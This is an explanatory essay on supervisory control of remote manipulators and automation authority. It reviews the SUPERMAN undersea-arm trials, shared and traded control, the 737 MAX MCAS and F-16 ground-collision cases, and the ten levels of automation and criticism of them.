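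Supervision saved the most time on getting and returning tools. Under supervision, the person had almost nothing to do in these tasks, which were also awkward to do by hand. Brooks and Sheridan measured this awkwardness by dividing a person's time in each manual mode by the same person's time with force feedback. The ratio was about the same for trained and untrained people on a given task, but across tasks it tended to rise with the number of independent movements the operator had to control: one for turning a valve, two for a nut (a turn and a pull), three for sampling and all six for the tools.

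The pattern did not always hold. Sampling was harder than removing a nut when people used the joystick and switches, as expected, but easier when they used a master arm without force feedback. The missing sense of touch hindered them with the nut but not with the sampling blocks. A designer therefore can't decide which jobs to automate first by counting movements alone.

### Why a person with force feedback was hard to beat

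The computer had to spend time converting coordinates, calculating paths and checking sensors. It also went through a fixed series of positions, while the operators adjusted and blended their movements as they went. In theory it should never have lost to them, because it could have recorded the best run a person ever made and repeated it. Brooks and Sheridan took the result as a guide to what later systems should improve. The calculating time was bound to shrink as processors became faster, but the fixed movements were a harder problem because faster processing would not help a computer determine when to depart from the plan.

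They also suggested joining several tasks into one program. In the trials, a person had to line up the arm separately for most tasks. If one initialisation could start a whole series, the person would do this slow step only once, and supervision might then outperform even force feedback. They did not test this. It would work best where later steps happen in known places, as when NUT-OFF leads into NUT-IN-BOX, and less well for 13 blocks scattered at random.

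### Errors and camera views

Supervisory control generally led to fewer errors than manual control, which for most tasks meant fewer collisions. The difference was sometimes very small. When getting a tool, operators with force feedback made only slightly more errors than under supervisory control, and Brooks and Sheridan doubted that the gap was statistically meaningful. In digging, no errors occurred under either supervisory or master-slave control.

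A new kind of error appeared in the sampling task, where the operator grasped a block and pressed a button to send it to the correct bucket. Working quickly through 13 blocks, people sometimes pressed the wrong button, and the arm delivered the block to the wrong place. An operator moving the block by hand would have had several seconds to notice the mistake.

Among the manual modes, errors mostly increased as the controls became harder to use, but on several tasks operators made fewer errors with the switches than with the joystick. The switches were so laborious that people used them more carefully. They also locked every movement except the one in use, so an operator turning a valve could not push the gripper sideways by mistake. The master arm left all six movements free all the time. The switches were the slowest controls, but they could be safer than faster ones, at least for a job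 that needs only one movement at a time.

A second camera helped with precise work, such as fitting a handle onto the thin pins, removing the nut or turning the valve. It made little difference to sampling and digging. It seemed to hinder getting a tool, since people were slower and made more errors with two views than with one. Brooks and Sheridan suspected that switching between screens took attention, and that a handle about 2 centimetres wide was large enough to find with a single view. They ran no significance tests on this comparison. Operators also had to stop now and then to aim the movable camera, so the thesis proposes having the computer keep it pointed at the gripper.

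The valve results suggest that supervision helps more when the operator's view is limited. Supervision was faster than every manual mode, including force feedback, with one camera but not with two. This makes sense because the program turns the valve by sensing force and doesn't need a picture, while a person working by hand does. But the results come from five runs per condition by one operator, who had also built the system.

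### Beginners gained the most

Untrained operators gained much more from supervisory control than trained ones. Under manual control, a beginner's average time on a task was, with one exception, longer than the slowest run by any trained operator using the same controls. Once the computer program started, it took the same time for everybody, so an operator's lack of skill slowed a job less when the computer did more of it.

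This result rests on the three tasks for which the trials included a beginner: getting a tool, returning it and removing the nut. The direction of the effect is hard to doubt, because the program's running time is fixed. The size of the gain is much less certain, because there was only one beginner per task. The trials also don't show how well a beginner would cope if a program failed, because they measured only programs that worked as intended.

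### Looking for a crossover

Sheridan and Verplank had suggested in 1978 that supervision would save time only above a certain level of task complexity. For a simple job, instructing the computer takes longer than doing the work by direct control. As jobs become more complex, both times increase, but the time under direct control increases faster, so supervision eventually becomes quicker.

The SUPERMAN tasks were not designed to test this, and nobody had an independent measure of their complexity. Brooks tried to infer each task's complexity from its manual time, assuming that manual time rises linearly with complexity. He then plotted the task's supervised time against the inferred complexity.

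The order of some tasks changed with the manual mode he started from. The nut came out as more complex than the valve with one set of controls and less complex with another. If the idea had worked, the order would have stayed the same, because a task does not become more complex when the operator changes controls. Brooks and Sheridan concluded that the results neither confirmed nor refuted the idea, and that the relationship was more complicated than the original sketch. The trials could hardly have settled the question anyway, because they left out programming time, which the 1978 proposal had counted.

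### Tired operators

People complained of fatigue and boredom during the manual trials, so they rested between runs, but nobody complained during the supervised trials, which they did without breaks between runs. Brooks and Sheridan realized this only afterwards. They thought it likely that supervision reduces fatigue over long periods, and that this benefit would matter more as tasks became longer and more complex.

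They added that they had not measured how tired the operators were, and the supervised runs were less demanding. If the rests affected the comparison of times, they presumably favored manual control, because the operators were fresher. *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, a preliminary evaluation of another system that traded control between person and computer, also indicated shorter task times under supervision and a preference for it over manual control. People's preference for supervision was thus fairly consistent across these studies, including McCandlish's, where supervision did not clearly save time.

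### From the laboratory to a free-swimming vehicle

Brooks had meant to repeat the trials with delayed signals and slow pictures, but the equipment was not ready in time. He and Sheridan argued that the trials were therefore a hard test for supervision, because operators using manual control had a continuous picture and an immediate response, and bad conditions could only make manual control worse.

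The argument holds for manual control, but bad conditions would slow supervision too. A person still has to put the gripper on the nut, and Black's trials had shown that delay badly slows precise placing. McCandlish's operators, who worked with a delay, gave fewer commands but did not clearly finish faster. The tasks most likely to benefit are those that need no placing by hand, such as fetching a tool from a rack on the vehicle.

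Delay would also change which manual mode supervision should be compared with. Force feedback was the only manual mode that came out ahead overall, but continuous force feedback becomes unstable when it is delayed, so an operator working by sound through several kilometres of water cannot use it. An operator working through a cable can, and on speed alone has little reason to prefer supervision.

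The US Navy was interested in the second case. The Naval Ocean Systems Center set out to develop a supervisory-controlled manipulator for a free-swimming submersible, in cooperation with the Geological Survey and the Office of Naval Research, which was sponsoring Sheridan's work at MIT. For such a vehicle, the relevant alternatives to supervisory control are the joystick, the switches and the master arm without force feedback. In the laboratory, supervisory control beat the joystick and the switches on all six tasks, but the master arm was still faster for sampling and digging. The trials could not show how much of that lead would remain with an eight-second wait.

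## Sharing control, trading control and final authority

In most of the SUPERMAN trials, the person and the computer took turns. For example, the operator drove the gripper to a nut, and the program then removed the nut. Sheridan and Verplank called this trading control. Whichever one has the task controls it completely until the next trade. They distinguished this from sharing control, in which both work on the same task at the same time.

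In their scheme, a supervisor can order the computer to act in either way.

### Four roles for the computer

The scheme gives the computer two possible roles when it shares control and two when it trades:

- Relieve (sharing): the computer makes the person's work easier. An operator moves an open jar with the arm while the computer keeps the gripper upright so that nothing spills.
- Extend (sharing): the computer raises the person's performance above its normal limit. It moves the arm along with a drifting object, and the operator does work on the object that would otherwise be too exact.
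- Back up (trading): the computer stands ready to take over if the person fails. If the signal from the ship drops out while an operator is driving the arm, the computer on the vehicle stops the arm and holds it still.
- Replace (trading): the computer does the whole task, as when NUT-OFF removes a nut.

Whether an aid relieves or extends the operator depends on who the operator is, since an aid that saves an expert some effort may let a beginner do a job for the first time. Whether control is shared or traded depends on what counts as one task. If carrying the jar is a single task, the operator and the computer share it. If moving the jar and keeping it upright are two tasks, the operator has traded control of the second to the computer. Sheridan and Verplank's scheme allowed a person to trade control of some tasks and keep the rest. The scheme had no quantitative theory behind it and was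 mainly useful for deciding which kinds of computer aid to build.

### Cancelling the target's movement

When a vehicle drifts beside its work, the operator must follow the object and work on it at the same time. Tani (1980), in *Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation with Compensation for Moving Target*, tested whether a computer could take over the tracking. He used a master-slave arm at MIT and a motorised table that carried the object. The table moved up to about 18 centimetres from its centre along each horizontal axis, in a mixture of slow and quick waves, and rose and fell by up to 2 centimetres.

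The computer added the object's movement to the commands going to the slave arm and subtracted it from the position coming back to the master:

slave's target = master's position + object's movement

master's target = slave's position − object's movement

Suppose the object drifts 10 centimetres to the right while the operator pushes the master 2 centimetres forward. The slave moves 10 centimetres right and 2 centimetres forward. The operator's hand moves only the 2 centimetres forward, so the object feels stationary to the operator.

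The computer had to update both arms 20 times a second because 10 updates a second made the movement too shaky. The arm also lagged behind its commands, so the computer had to aim at where the table would be a tenth of a second later, or slightly later for vertical movement.

Operators did three tasks with the table still, with it moving and the computer compensating, and with it moving without compensation. In the first task, they moved a peg around a ring of holes little more than a millimetre wider than its pin. Compensation cut the time by 26 to 41 percent, although some operators were still as much as 51 percent slower than with a still table. In the second, they traced a rectangle with a marker pen, and Tani averaged the eight largest errors in each trace. Compensation reduced this average by a factor of about two and a half, but it was still about twice as large as with a still table.

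The third task was to turn a valve twice, and compensation brought no significant improvement. Tani reasoned that the gripper holds a valve firmly, so the valve pulls the arm along, whereas with the peg the operator has to start and aim each movement. Turning a valve with this arm was about equally awkward in all three conditions. He suggested that the result might differ if the operator only positioned the gripper and the computer then turned the valve, as in Brooks's trials. Trading control might therefore suit this task better than sharing it.

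The experiment was easier than work at sea because the computer was driving the table and so had the table's movements in advance. At sea, it would have to measure the movement and predict it a fraction of a second ahead, which Tani acknowledged might be hard. A year later, another of Sheridan's students, Hirabayashi, studied compensation for random motion in *Supervisory Manipulation for Assembling Mechanical Parts While Compensating for Relative Motion* (1981).

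### Steering a crawler along the seabed

In Tani's system, the computer and the operator did separate parts of the work. In haptic shared control, both act on the same control stick. Motors push the stick towards the position the computer has calculated, and the operator can go along with the push or resist it.

Wang (2014), in *Haptic Shared Control in Deep Sea Mining*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared haptic shared control with manual and supervisory control on a simulated 16-ton seabed crawler. Twelve male students drove it along a marked path with two joysticks, one for each track, and turned by running one track faster than the other. They also had to avoid 12 obstacles that appeared at short notice and count markers on a second screen, which measured their spare attention. Each student drove the course once under each form of control, and the order varied between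 students.

Under haptic shared control, the force on each joystick followed this rule:

force = (normal stiffness + extra stiffness) × (joystick angle − recommended angle)

The further the crawler strayed from the path, the more stiffly the joystick resisted a wrong movement. Under supervisory control, the computer drove at full speed while the student watched. The student could take control by pulling either joystick back far enough. The computer resumed driving once the crawler was within 0.6 metres of the path and both joysticks were nearly fully forward.

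Neither aid could detect obstacles or cope with the slip near the end of the course, when the left track lost 20 percent of its maximum grip and the right track lost 40 percent. The students knew they would have to deal with such events themselves and had practised recovering from one slip, but Wang did not tell them another was coming.

| Average result | Manual | Haptic shared | Supervisory |
|---|---|---|---|
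| Distance from the path in normal steering (root mean square) | 0.45 m | 0.35 m | 0.22 m |
| Steering activity in normal steering | 9.1° | 11.9° | 5.2° |
| Steering activity while recovering from the slip | 18.2° | 21.0° | 21.1° |
| Share of obstacles hit | 14.6% | 25.7% | 18.8% |

"Steering activity" is how much the difference between the two joystick angles varied. In normal steering, haptic shared control reduced the distance from the path by 22 percent and supervisory control reduced it by 52 percent. On the counting task, students answered 90 percent correctly under supervisory control and 84 percent under manual control. Haptic shared control had no clear effect on the counting scores of the group as a whole.

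Whether the aids saved effort depends on how effort is measured. Supervisory control roughly halved steering activity in normal driving, while haptic shared control increased it, apparently because the computer corrected small errors that the students would have tolerated. But the force students put on the joysticks varied more with either aid than without one, even in normal driving. During the slip, the force varied most under haptic shared control, because the joysticks still pushed towards a course that no longer suited the situation.

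During the slip, the crawler strayed significantly further from the path under supervisory control than under manual control. Haptic shared control did not differ significantly from either. Wang counted only each student's first slip, because they would expect later ones, which left four students in each condition. Students also took longer to react to obstacles under supervisory control, averaging 1.55 seconds compared with 1.27 under manual control.

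Wang concluded that supervisory control reduced the students' awareness of the situation and that haptic shared control largely preserved it. This is plausible, but the study inferred awareness from reaction times and steering errors rather than measuring it directly. The supervised crawler also travelled at full speed by default, so it would stray further in the same reaction time. The evidence that haptic shared control preserves awareness is weaker still, because a real difference can easily go undetected in a group of four.

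The collision results point the other way, though the differences between conditions were not statistically significant. Students reacted too late to steer clear in nine collisions under haptic shared control, one under manual control and two under supervisory control. Wang attributed this to the simulator, which showed obstacles at a shorter distance when the crawler was moving slowly, as it was under haptic guidance. Shared control also keeps a person steering but requires them to overpower the computer when it is wrong. The guidance pushed students back towards the path when they needed to leave it, and some may have hesitated to resist.

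### Why taking over is hard

Pilots can take over from an autopilot by disengaging it and moving the stick. The stick sets a rate of change, so the aircraft continues from wherever it is. An arm controlled by a joystick or switches behaves the same way. A master-slave arm is different, because each position of the master corresponds to a position of the slave.

SUPERMAN needed a TAKEOVER state to remove any mismatch between the master and slave arms. When a program ended normally, the computer returned the slave to its starting point, where it matched the master again. An operator who took over in an emergency interrupted the program before that happened. If the system had restored the normal connection at once, the slave would have jumped to the master's position and might have hit something on the way.

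Brooks and Sheridan considered having the master follow the slave throughout the program, but rejected this because some movements were too complicated for the operator's hand to follow. They decided instead to keep the difference between the arms at the moment of takeover and then remove it gradually.

Suppose, for example, that the slave is 20 centimetres to the right of where the master's position would put it. The computer begins by adding 20 centimetres to every command and reduces this offset by 2 centimetres a second, so the arms match after 10 seconds. During that time, the slave drifts left at 2 centimetres a second even if the operator's hand is still. A faster correction would end the mismatch sooner but cause a more disturbing drift.

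Leaving the mismatch in place also causes problems. The joints of the two arms are at different angles, so a leftward push on the master may move the slave upwards. Brooks and Sheridan call this cross coupling. They cite earlier work by Vertut in which operators could compensate for a 30-degree rotation of the master relative to the slave, but their performance deteriorated badly beyond 45 degrees. An operator may be able to tolerate cross coupling when backing the arm away from danger, but perhaps not when doing delicate work.

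Brooks and Sheridan studied the problem in a small set of trials with two operators, who had 15 minutes' practice with each type of control. They first varied how quickly the computer removed the mismatch and asked the operators for their opinions. They then simulated an emergency. The slave arm moved a pen over paper along a random path, and if the pen crossed into a marked circle, the operator had to pull on the master to take control and steer the pen. Brooks and Sheridan measured speed and accuracy under master-slave and joystick control. They also tested how steadily each operator could hold the arm for 10 seconds.

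These trials produced a workable rate of correction for SUPERMAN, but it was based on two people's judgement. Brooks and Sheridan did not have time to measure how different rates affected performance. They also saw no way for the computer to determine how much accuracy an emergency would require, so they let the operator speed up the correction by pressing the STOP button. A small mismatch usually disappeared before the operator noticed it.

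Both people in the trials were watching the arm and waiting for the pen to reach the circle, so they did not face another difficulty of takeover, the loss of awareness that can come from monitoring a machine for a long time.

### Who may start a trade

On SUPERMAN, the operator could start a trade of control in either direction, and a red panic button cut the power to the arms. When control passed to the master, the arm gave a small jerk so the operator would notice.

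The computer also cancelled a program and returned control to the operator if it calculated that the arm could not reach one of the positions. If the arm hit something during a program, the computer backed the arm away, beeped several times and stopped. The operator then chose whether to continue the program or take over. These interruptions were fairly safe because a stationary arm can wait for a decision. A person has much less time when a computer gives up control of a moving car or aircraft.

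The remaining possibility is that the computer takes control from the person. Brooks and Sheridan list emergency takeover by the computer as a form of trading, and a computer acting as a back-up has to take over in this way.

Adaptive automation makes trading control a normal part of the work. Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program*, a collection of US Navy research, defines it as automation that has some freedom to change its own status or form. It can switch itself on or off, with or without the pilot's explicit consent. The hope was to keep a fighter pilot's workload near its best level by having the computer take on tasks when the pilot had too much to do and return them when the pilot was less busy.

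A designer can have control change hands in response to a critical event in the mission, such as an attack, or a measurement of the pilot, such as falling performance or a sign of high workload. An event is easier to define, but one pilot may be overwhelmed when it happens while another has time to spare. A measurement allows the trigger to suit the individual pilot, but it can be wrong, and falling performance may show up only after the pilot needed help.

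The designer must also decide how the computer will change the pilot's task. The computer can take over the whole task, which is called trading, or part of it, which is called sharing. It can also leave the task with the pilot but change its demands, for instance by accepting spoken commands instead of manual ones. Morrison and two colleagues combined these options with the kind of decision involved, and found little or no evidence about how some of the combinations affected pilots.

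One of their provisional guidelines was to automate the harder or less rewarding tasks first, because pilots tend to neglect them. They called this "implicit pilot consent". This consent is weak, because a pilot who has put a task aside for a minute may have a plan for it. Frequent switching also brings more takeovers, and each one can leave the pilot unsure who is doing what.

### The argument for giving people the last word

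Final authority is the right to prevail when the person and the computer disagree, and the side that has control of a task does not necessarily have it. A pilot who engages the autopilot has traded control away but can still switch the autopilot off. Similarly, at one level of the 1978 ten-level scale, the system gives a person time to veto an action before acting on its own.

A common argument, especially in aviation, is that people must always have final authority:

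1. People bear the responsibility for what happens.
2. People can handle situations that the designers did not foresee.
3. Therefore people must prevail whenever they and the computer disagree.

The argument from responsibility is partly about fairness, because it is wrong to blame people for events they had no power to prevent. This is a good reason to keep responsibility and authority together, but it also allows a machine to have authority if its manufacturer takes responsibility. A car's airbag inflates without the driver's approval, and if it inflates for no reason, the driver expects the manufacturer to be held responsible.

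Formal authority to override automation is also of little use if the person cannot exercise it. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. False readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

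The pilots were responsible for these flights and in one sense had final authority, because they could use switches on the control stand to cut power to the motor that MCAS used. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew did not know it existed. They could stop it briefly with the thumb switches that adjust the tail, but it started again about five seconds later. Pulling back on the control column, which interrupted automatic nose-down adjustments on older 737s, did not stop MCAS. On SUPERMAN, by contrast, the operator could take over by pulling on the master.

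The Ethiopian crew knew about the cutoff switches and used them. They then had to adjust the tail with a hand wheel, which the force of the air at high speed made extremely hard to turn. They apparently switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. A person responsible for a machine therefore needs more than an off switch. They need to know what the machine is doing, and they need time to respond and a way of stopping it that works under the conditions in which it fails.

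### Can people handle the unforeseen?

MCAS is also good evidence for the second premise. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. A third pilot was travelling in the cockpit. The crew had not been told about MCAS either, but they cut the power to the tail motor and landed safely. They could see that the software's action made no sense, although the software had no way to check the reading from its single sensor.

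Still, the next crew could not overcome the same fault. The premise is true if it means that people sometimes solve problems nobody prepared them for, but it doesn't follow that they will do so reliably or in time. The premise also has little bearing on emergencies that designers have foreseen.

Before each flight, the crew work out a decision speed, V1, in case an engine fails during take-off. If an engine fails below V1, they should brake, because there is enough runway left to stop. Above V1, they should continue, because the aircraft can take off on its remaining power but may run off the end of the runway if they try to stop. The rule is simple, but the crew may have only a second or two to apply it, and the alarm may be false.

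Around 2000 Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, used probability theory to work out who should make this decision. He assumed that neither the pilot nor the computer was perfectly reliable. He found that the pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, because there is time to check whether the alarm is real. The computer should decide when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. Between these extremes, the answer depends on the circumstances. Therefore, neither the pilot nor the computer should have authority throughout the take-off.

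### What a disagreement costs

A calculation with invented figures shows why the answer changes. Suppose that any wrong decision causes a loss of 100 units, and that the computer is wrong after 2 percent of alarms and the pilot after 1 percent. Near V1, the pilot hesitates too long after a further 10 percent of alarms, which causes the same loss.

| Situation | Expected loss if the pilot decides | Expected loss if the computer decides |
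|---|---|---|
| Well below V1 | 1% × 100 = 1 | 2% × 100 = 2 |
| Almost at V1 | (1% + 10%) × 100 = 11 | 2% × 100 = 2 |
| Almost at V1, with an unreliable sensor | (1% + 10%) × 100 = 11 | 15% × 100 = 15 |

The pilot has better judgement than the computer in all three rows, but near V1 that advantage is too small to make up for the delay. A bad sensor then reverses the result again. So the third step of the argument fails as a general rule. Even if people bear the responsibility and are better at handling surprises, giving them final authority can lead to more accidents.

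However, the calculation has a weakness that strengthens the case for human authority. It requires an error rate for the computer, which engineers can estimate only from the situations they think to test. The estimate therefore leaves out the unforeseen cases that the second premise describes. For example, the 2 percent in the second row would look correct until the sensor failed in a new way. A designer should give the computer final authority only if it has a clear advantage, not just a slightly lower expected loss.

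The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on the F-16 fighter comes close to meeting that standard. The US Air Force began using it in 2014. It predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a digital map of the terrain, and takes control if a crash is imminent. It then rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up and returns control to the pilot. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona and so could not have responded to a warning or vetoed the recovery.

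A conscious pilot can override this system, so it doesn't quite show that the computer should have final authority. It does act without the pilot's consent beforehand. This works because the system doesn't act until almost the last moment, when an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already. If a recovery is still needed then, the pilot is probably unconscious, disoriented or looking at something else. An unnecessary recovery usually does little harm, since the aircraft only climbs for a few seconds.

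Like the F-16 system, MCAS acted without the pilots' consent but left them a way to stop it. The F-16 system, however, makes one brief correction away from the ground and then returns control to the pilot, while MCAS could repeatedly push the nose towards the ground on the evidence of one sensor. When the US regulator cleared the 737 MAX to fly again in 2020, it required MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time the reading became too high. It also required that pilots be able to counteract MCAS by pulling on the column.

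### When each side should prevail

The person should have final authority when there is time to think, when the computer depends on information it can't check, or when the designers may never have considered the situation. The person must also know what the computer is doing and be able to stop it quickly. Most undersea manipulation meets the first condition, because the operator can usually stop the arm and look. A long delay on the link weakens the case for giving the operator final authority, because the arm may already have broken something by the time the operator sees it pushing too hard. It then makes sense to have a local limit on force, which the operator couldn't overrule in time anyway.

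The case for giving the computer final authority is strongest when a correct response is needed faster than a person can give it, or when the person may be incapacitated. The danger should also be well defined, the sensors should be independent of one another, and a false alarm should do much less harm than a missed one. Even then, designers can often let the computer act first and let the person cancel the action. They should withhold that override only if people would misuse it more often than they would use it to correct a fault. This may well be true near V1, because a pilot who overrules a correct decision to continue could leave the aircraft with too little runway to stop or take off.

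## The ten levels of automation and the dispute about them

The F-16's recovery system acts first and lets the pilot cancel, while SUPERMAN's operator had to press a button before a program would run. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank ranked arrangements like these on a scale of ten levels of automation. Each level specifies how much of a decision the computer makes and what say the person has in it.

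Most later authors quote a restatement from 2000 by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who also proposed rating four kinds of function separately. The two versions differ more than their shared numbering suggests. In plain words, they are:

| Level | 1978 list | 2000 restatement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action |
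| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The computer offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | The computer helps work out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
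| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then acts |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did | The computer acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked | The computer acts and tells the person only if asked |
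| 9 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person if it decides the person should know | The computer acts and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all and, if it does, whether to tell the person | The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

The 1978 column follows the list as later authors reproduce it, and their copies vary. Designing Buildings, a reference site for the construction industry, describes level 1 as the operator doing the task and turning it over to the computer to implement. PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers, prints a "revised" version in which the person does the whole task "except for actual operation by machine". In both versions a machine carries out the work even at level 1, as one would expect from authors writing about teleoperators, whereas the 2000 version of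 level 1 doesn't need a computer.

The other differences affect how people classify real systems. A program that shows all the options and recommends one is at level 3 on the 1978 list, but is closer to level 4 on the restatement. Level 6 gives the person "plenty of time" to stop the action on the 1978 list, but only a limited time on the restatement. At level 10 on the 1978 list, the computer may still report what it did, but unlike at level 9, it also decides whether the job needs doing. An author who gives only a level number should therefore say which version it comes from.

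### What changes from one level to the next

The following table uses the 2000 version and separates the questions that the scale combines.

| Level | Who works out the options | Who selects | The person's say before the action | Who acts | What the person hears afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Complete | Person | Not specified |
| 2 | Computer | Person | Complete | Person | Not specified |
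| 3 | Computer, which shows only a few | Person, from the shortlist | Complete | Person | Not specified |
| 4 | Computer | Computer proposes, person decides | Complete | Person | Not specified |
| 5 | Computer | Computer | Must approve | Computer | Not specified |
| 6 | Computer | Computer | Can veto within a time limit | Computer | Not specified |
| 7 | Computer | Computer | None | Computer | Always told |
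| 8 | Computer | Computer | None | Computer | Told on request |
| 9 | Computer | Computer | None | Computer | Told if the computer decides to |
| 10 | Computer | Computer | None | Computer | Nothing |

The steps differ in size and kind. Between levels 4 and 5, the person goes from carrying out a suggestion to approving it, which may mean pressing a different button. Between 5 and 6, the person's silence goes from blocking the action to allowing it. Between 6 and 7, the person loses any say before the computer acts. From level 7 to level 10, the computer makes the decision and only its reporting to the person changes.

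### A snagged line at five levels

Suppose a vehicle without a cable is recovering an instrument package from a wreck 6,100 metres down. The line to the package snags on the wreckage. The vehicle can cut the line and lose the package, back out the way it came, or wait for the current to turn. The same decision looks like this at five levels:

- Level 2: the computer lists the three choices. The operator picks one and steers the arm or the vehicle accordingly.
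- Level 4: the computer recommends cutting. The operator can ignore this, and has to work the cutter to follow it.
- Level 5: the computer recommends cutting and asks for permission. If the operator agrees, the computer makes the cut.
- Level 6: the computer announces that it will cut the line in 60 seconds unless the operator stops it.
- Level 9: the computer cuts the line and reports this only if it classes the loss of the package as important.

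If the operator has left the desk, the computer cuts the line at level 6 but not at level 5. The acoustic link also shortens the time available for a veto. The announcement takes about 4 seconds to reach the ship and the veto takes 4 seconds to return, so a 60-second window leaves the operator 52 seconds to think, and a 10-second window would leave 2.

If the link fails altogether, the vehicle at level 5 stays snagged until its batteries run out, whereas at level 6 it frees itself. The more cautious level depends on whether the vehicle or the package is harder to replace, so a higher level is not always riskier.

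### Cases that are hard to place

The same vehicle might be at level 5 for cutting a line, which needs approval, and at level 7 for backing away from an obstacle, which doesn't. Averaging the two would give level 6, which describes a veto that the operator doesn't have for either action.

A single job can contain decisions at different levels of automation. SUPERMAN's operator chose to run NUT-OFF, but the computer decided after each pull whether to give the nut another half-turn, without requesting approval or reporting the decision. The operator could stop the program but could not veto an individual half-turn. The level therefore depends on where an analyst divides one decision from the next.

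The Patriot air-defence missile is a harder case because its operators did have a veto. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve a launch (level 5). In automatic mode, the operator has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision (level 6). Crews usually left the system in automatic mode.

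On 23 March 2003 a Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado in friendly airspace. Two days later an American F-16 pilot, warned that a hostile radar was targeting him, fired at what turned out to be a Patriot battery. On 2 April another Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning from a mission. Cummings and colleagues report that problems in the automatic mode are believed to have led to these incidents. The radar could show false targets when other batteries were operating nearby, and 15 seconds was too short to rule these out and check whether a real aircraft was friendly.

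A system that gives the operator 15 seconds to veto a launch is level 6 under the 2000 wording, which requires only a limited time to veto, but not under the 1978 wording, which requires plenty of time. It isn't quite level 7 either, because a quick operator could sometimes stop a launch. The 1978 wording therefore has no level that fits this system, but it does require enough time for a veto to be useful. For example, an operator who needs 40 seconds to check a target with another unit can only guess whether to veto within 15 seconds.

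The third difficulty is that a computer at level 9, which decides what to report, can keep a person better informed than one at level 8, which reports only on request. A vehicle that makes thousands of small corrections an hour has to leave most of them out of its reports, and an operator may well prefer a computer that reports serious events unprompted over one that mentions a lost instrument only when asked.

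Selective reporting also matters before the action, but the scale doesn't account for it there. At level 5, the computer might request approval to cut the line without mentioning that the package is still attached. The operator's approval would be genuine but badly informed. At level 3, a computer that leaves the best option off its shortlist has more influence on the result than its level indicates.

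### Several scales in one

These cases lead to the objection that the ten levels combine several dimensions. Levels 2 to 4 mainly concern who works out and selects options, levels 5 and 6 concern permission, and levels 7 to 9 concern information. A designer could change any of these dimensions separately. For example, a computer could act without permission but explain every option it had considered.

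In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues call it a myth that autonomy has only one dimension. They distinguish a machine's ability to manage without help from its freedom to act without outside control. The snagged vehicle might be able to cut a line perfectly but lack permission, while another that cuts badly might have permission because its link is unreliable. The ten levels record permission fairly well but do not measure competence, so a higher level is not evidence that a machine is more intelligent.

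People have often read the levels of automation as stages to progress through. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, criticised military planners for turning such levels into development roadmaps, with each level a milestone on the way to the next. Programmes then aim for a more independent vehicle when they should be asking which combination of person and machine would do the mission best. The Board wrote that this had produced brittle designs, which needed extra staff to fill the gaps and adapted poorly to new missions.

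The Board traced many of these roadmaps to popular versions of Sheridan's work. It defended the original purpose of the levels, to provide a vocabulary for the state of the interaction at a given moment, but complained that readers took them to describe a whole vehicle for a whole mission. A mission involves many functions, some running at the same time. A person may control some while the computer handles others, so a system can be at several levels at once.

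The Board recommended that the Department abandon levels and examine which members of the command structure each design's automation serves, how the division of work changes during the mission, and what the automation makes worse elsewhere in the system. For example, a plan that is optimal for the expected situation may fail badly in an unexpected one.

This is a strong objection to rating vehicles. It is weaker as an explanation of why military programmes went wrong, because in the same report the Board also blamed rushed deployment, poor training and purchasing rules built around hardware, and did not separate the effect of the roadmaps from these. The Board also kept part of the idea it rejected by describing autonomy as a single continuum, without numbered steps, from complete human control to broad delegation.

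### Work that depends on other work

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, object to dividing tasks by levels. They want designers to start from interdependence, meaning how each party's work depends on the other's. They also list supervisory control among the approaches that rely on levels of autonomy as a benchmark. That claim is weaker than their objection to the scale. It is too sweeping, because Ferrell and Sheridan proposed supervisory control in 1967, eleven years before the scale appeared.

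Suppose two vehicles are lifting the package together, one controlled by an operator and the other running at level 7. When the automatic vehicle backs away from an obstacle, the load swings towards the operator's vehicle. Level 7 correctly describes the computer as free to act first and report afterwards. But the operator needs to know about the movement before it happens, even though nobody has to approve it. Giving the automatic vehicle more freedom increases this need, because the operator can no longer assume that it will stay still.

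A designer who looks only at levels might lower the vehicle to level 5, which would make the operator approve every small movement. If the designer also considered the interdependence, they might instead have both vehicles display their next few seconds of planned movement and leave the permission unchanged. This would address the actual problem, but the scale doesn't include it as an option.

### Does the scale help a designer?

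Jamieson and Skraaning report in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that practitioners have tried using levels and abandoned them. A working group for the US aviation regulator found that several airlines had started with policies that ranked cockpit automation in a strict hierarchy. After some experience, the airlines concluded that no such hierarchy existed. Pilots choose the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions independently, in combinations that can't be ranked from less to more automation. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

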